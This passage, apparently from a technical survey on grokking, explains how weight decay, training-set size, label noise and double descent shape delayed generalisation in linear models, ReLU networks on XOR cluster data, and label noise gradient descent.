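| 200 | 0.0001 | 4,600 | 11,400 |

Halving the weight decay doubles the minimum wait, while halving the number of examples hardly changes it. With fewer examples, however, the model fits its training set sooner, so the delay still grows. The paper's simulations show the same pattern. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, most of the extra delay comes from slower generalisation.

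"Generalise" also has a weaker meaning in this setup. A model with every weight at zero has a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold for success. The model therefore succeeds once it has lost its random starting weights, whether or not it has learned the rule behind the labels. With 100 examples and 1,000 weights, even unlimited training would bring the loss down only to about 0.0009.

The dependence on weight decay may still apply more widely. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) for linear models trained with momentum, where β is the share of each update carried over to the next. The delay Kim measured in modular addition scaled the same way.

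### When the data barely cover the inputs

A linear model with more examples than weights shows an effect closer to that of scarcity in modular arithmetic. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained one without weight decay to imitate another linear model. Every weight affects the training loss in this case, but some combinations of weights affect it only slightly, because the training inputs by chance vary little in those directions. Training corrects these combinations slowly, and their errors affect test loss more because test inputs vary equally in all directions, so test loss falls later than training loss.

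For d inputs and N examples, with r = d/N, the delay is approximately

ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

The next table applies this to 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Examples (N) | r | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 140 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 720 |
| 1,235 | 0.81 | 11,500 |
| 1,111 | 0.90 | 56,000 |

Cutting the training set from 4,000 examples to 2,000 multiplies the delay by about five, and so does cutting it from 1,235 to 1,111. With fewer than 1,000 examples, some errors never shrink and the model cannot generalise perfectly. The delay rises steeply as the training set shrinks towards this critical size, as Power and colleagues found with permutations, even though the linear model has no hidden rule to discover. Adding irrelevant inputs also raises r, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) similarly reports that adding spurious inputs can widen the gap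 between training and test accuracy.

Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct when its squared error is below a threshold. Accuracy rises sharply as the test loss passes this threshold, even though the loss itself falls smoothly. A sudden jump in accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean the model has switched from memorising to understanding.

Random errors in the training labels leave a permanent error in this model's predictions, which limits its final accuracy, but they do not change how fast it learns. Final accuracy is about 95% if the average squared error settles at a quarter of the threshold, 68% if it settles at the threshold, and 38% if it settles at four times the threshold. A researcher who measures the time to reach 95% would therefore see it increase with noise until the model never reached 95%, even though the speed of learning had not changed. This could explain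 some of the delay measured in noisy modular arithmetic, but not the delay in runs that eventually reach nearly 100%.

Weight decay is not needed for delayed generalization in this model, and it can keep another model from reaching its target test accuracy. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analysed a classifier that receives one weak but perfectly reliable input and many irrelevant ones. The classifier first fits the training labels using chance patterns in the irrelevant inputs, and only later learns to rely on the useful one. With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant inputs, it grokked without weight decay, but a weight decay of 0.001 kept its test accuracy below the 95% target.

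By their formula, the highest weight decay that still allows success is about 0.00017 for a useful input of strength 0.01, as in that run. With 800 examples, the limit would be 0.0022, about 13 times as high. When irrelevant inputs outnumber examples, test accuracy ends at chance.

### A proof that includes wrong labels

In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that a network can fit wrong labels while performing at chance on new examples, and later generalise while still fitting those labels. The task has two classes, each made up of two clusters of points. One class has its clusters centred on μ₁ and −μ₁, and the other on μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. A linear classifier cannot separate the classes, because a linear score that rises towards μ₁ falls towards −μ₁.

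The training set contains n points, and each label has a probability ξ of being flipped before training begins. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and uses all the examples at every step. If the assumptions below hold, then with high probability:

- After the first step, it fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but its test accuracy is about 50%.
- From about step Cn^0.01 to step √n, it still fits every training label, but its test error is close to zero.

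C is a large constant that the proof does not specify.

The network can fit all the training labels in one step because the points have so many dimensions that any two are almost perpendicular, so changing the weights to fit one label barely affects the others. After this first step, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier, which cannot solve the task. In later steps, its neurons turn towards the four cluster centres.

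The proof requires data with a very large number of dimensions. It assumes that d is at least Cn²‖μ‖² and that ‖μ‖² is at least Cn^0.51 × √d, where d is the number of dimensions and ‖μ‖ is the distance of each centre from the origin. Together, these conditions require d to be at least C⁴n^5.02. Even if C were 1, a training set of n = 100 points would need about 11 billion dimensions. The proof also assumes small steps, starting weights that are small compared with the first step, and at least Cn^0.02 neurons.

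The share of flipped labels, ξ, can be at most 1/C, however large the training set is. The proof does not show whether that limit is 10%, 1% or less. It also covers ξ = 0, so the network does not need wrong labels to show this pattern.

The proven delay may be very short. For a million examples, n^0.01 is only 1.15, so the second stage begins after little more than C steps. *To Grok Grokking* notes that test accuracy could start to improve at the second step. The proof also covers only the steps up to √n, because after that the flipped labels might dominate the updates.

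The order in which the network learns the rule and memorises the flipped labels depends on how distinct the clusters are. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on the same task with cluster centres further from the origin. In that work, the network reached perfect test accuracy while its training error was still close to the share of flipped labels, so it had learned the rule before it memorised those labels.

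### Double descent during training

Wrong labels can also cause the double descent over training time mentioned earlier, which is easy to confuse with grokking because both end with a late improvement. In a grokking run, test accuracy might be 1% at three successive checks and 99% at the next. In double descent, the network learns something useful early on, loses part of it and then recovers, so test accuracy might go from 70% down to 60% and then up to 75%.

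Generalisation time, as defined earlier, can hide this difference, which is visible only in the full curve. With a threshold of 65%, the invented run above would count as generalising at the first check, and the measure would miss the later fall and recovery. With a threshold of 72%, the run would seem to have generalised late.

In the *Two Speeds of Learning* example, double descent disappeared when the researchers removed the wrong labels. For the run with wrong labels, they again fitted a new final layer to the network's internal values. The new layer classified correctly labelled examples better than the original one did, so the original layer was not making full use of what the network had learned.

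As test accuracy fell, the classes became harder to separate using the network's internal values. Test accuracy then rose again while the network was increasingly learning from noisy labels, with updates to the final layer matching those labels more closely than the correct ones. In the arithmetic tasks, the classes became easier to separate throughout training. This distinguishes grokking from double descent more clearly than the shape of the accuracy curve alone.

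### Wrong labels that change at every step

All the wrong labels discussed so far stay the same throughout training, so a network can memorise them. If the labels to flip are randomly chosen again at each step, there is no fixed error to memorise. With a flip probability of 10%, an example has its correct label in about 900 of 1,000 steps. The corruption fraction, ξ, does not describe this kind of noise because no fixed set of examples is mislabelled.

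Changing the flips can even help a network to generalise, because it limits how confident the network can become about any one example. For a two-class task with the usual logistic loss, let z be the network's score for the true label, where zero means undecided. With correct labels, a higher z always lowers the loss. If each label flips with probability q, the average loss is lowest at

z = ln((1 − q)/q),

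which is about 2.2 for q = 0.1. Raising the score beyond that costs more when the label is flipped than it gains when the label is correct.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, proved that label noise gradient descent can let a network generalise when it would otherwise fail. In their task, half of each input contains a weak pattern that reveals the true label, and the other half contains random numbers. Each input has far more random numbers than there are training examples, so a network can use them to memorise the training set and ignore the pattern. The labels in the original data are all correct.

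With ordinary gradient descent, the network reached an arbitrarily low training loss, but its test error was still at least 24%. When a new set of labels was flipped at each step, training loss stayed well above zero, but test error became very small if the inputs had enough dimensions. The flips kept memorisation below a fixed level while the weights that respond to the useful pattern continued to grow. The proof requires the flip probability to be at most a small, unspecified constant, but high enough that the number of flips at each step stays close to its average.

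Huang and colleagues also trained an image network on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and added increasing amounts of noise to the photographs. Training with changing label flips gave higher test accuracy than ordinary training, and the advantage grew as the photographs became noisier.

Generalisation can still be slow with this method. In their comparison, the network with changing labels needed more steps to generalise than the ordinary network needed to fit its training set. But the network with changing labels never fitted that set closely, so its slow improvement is not grokking as defined here. The proof does not show whether the ordinary network would have generalised with further training.
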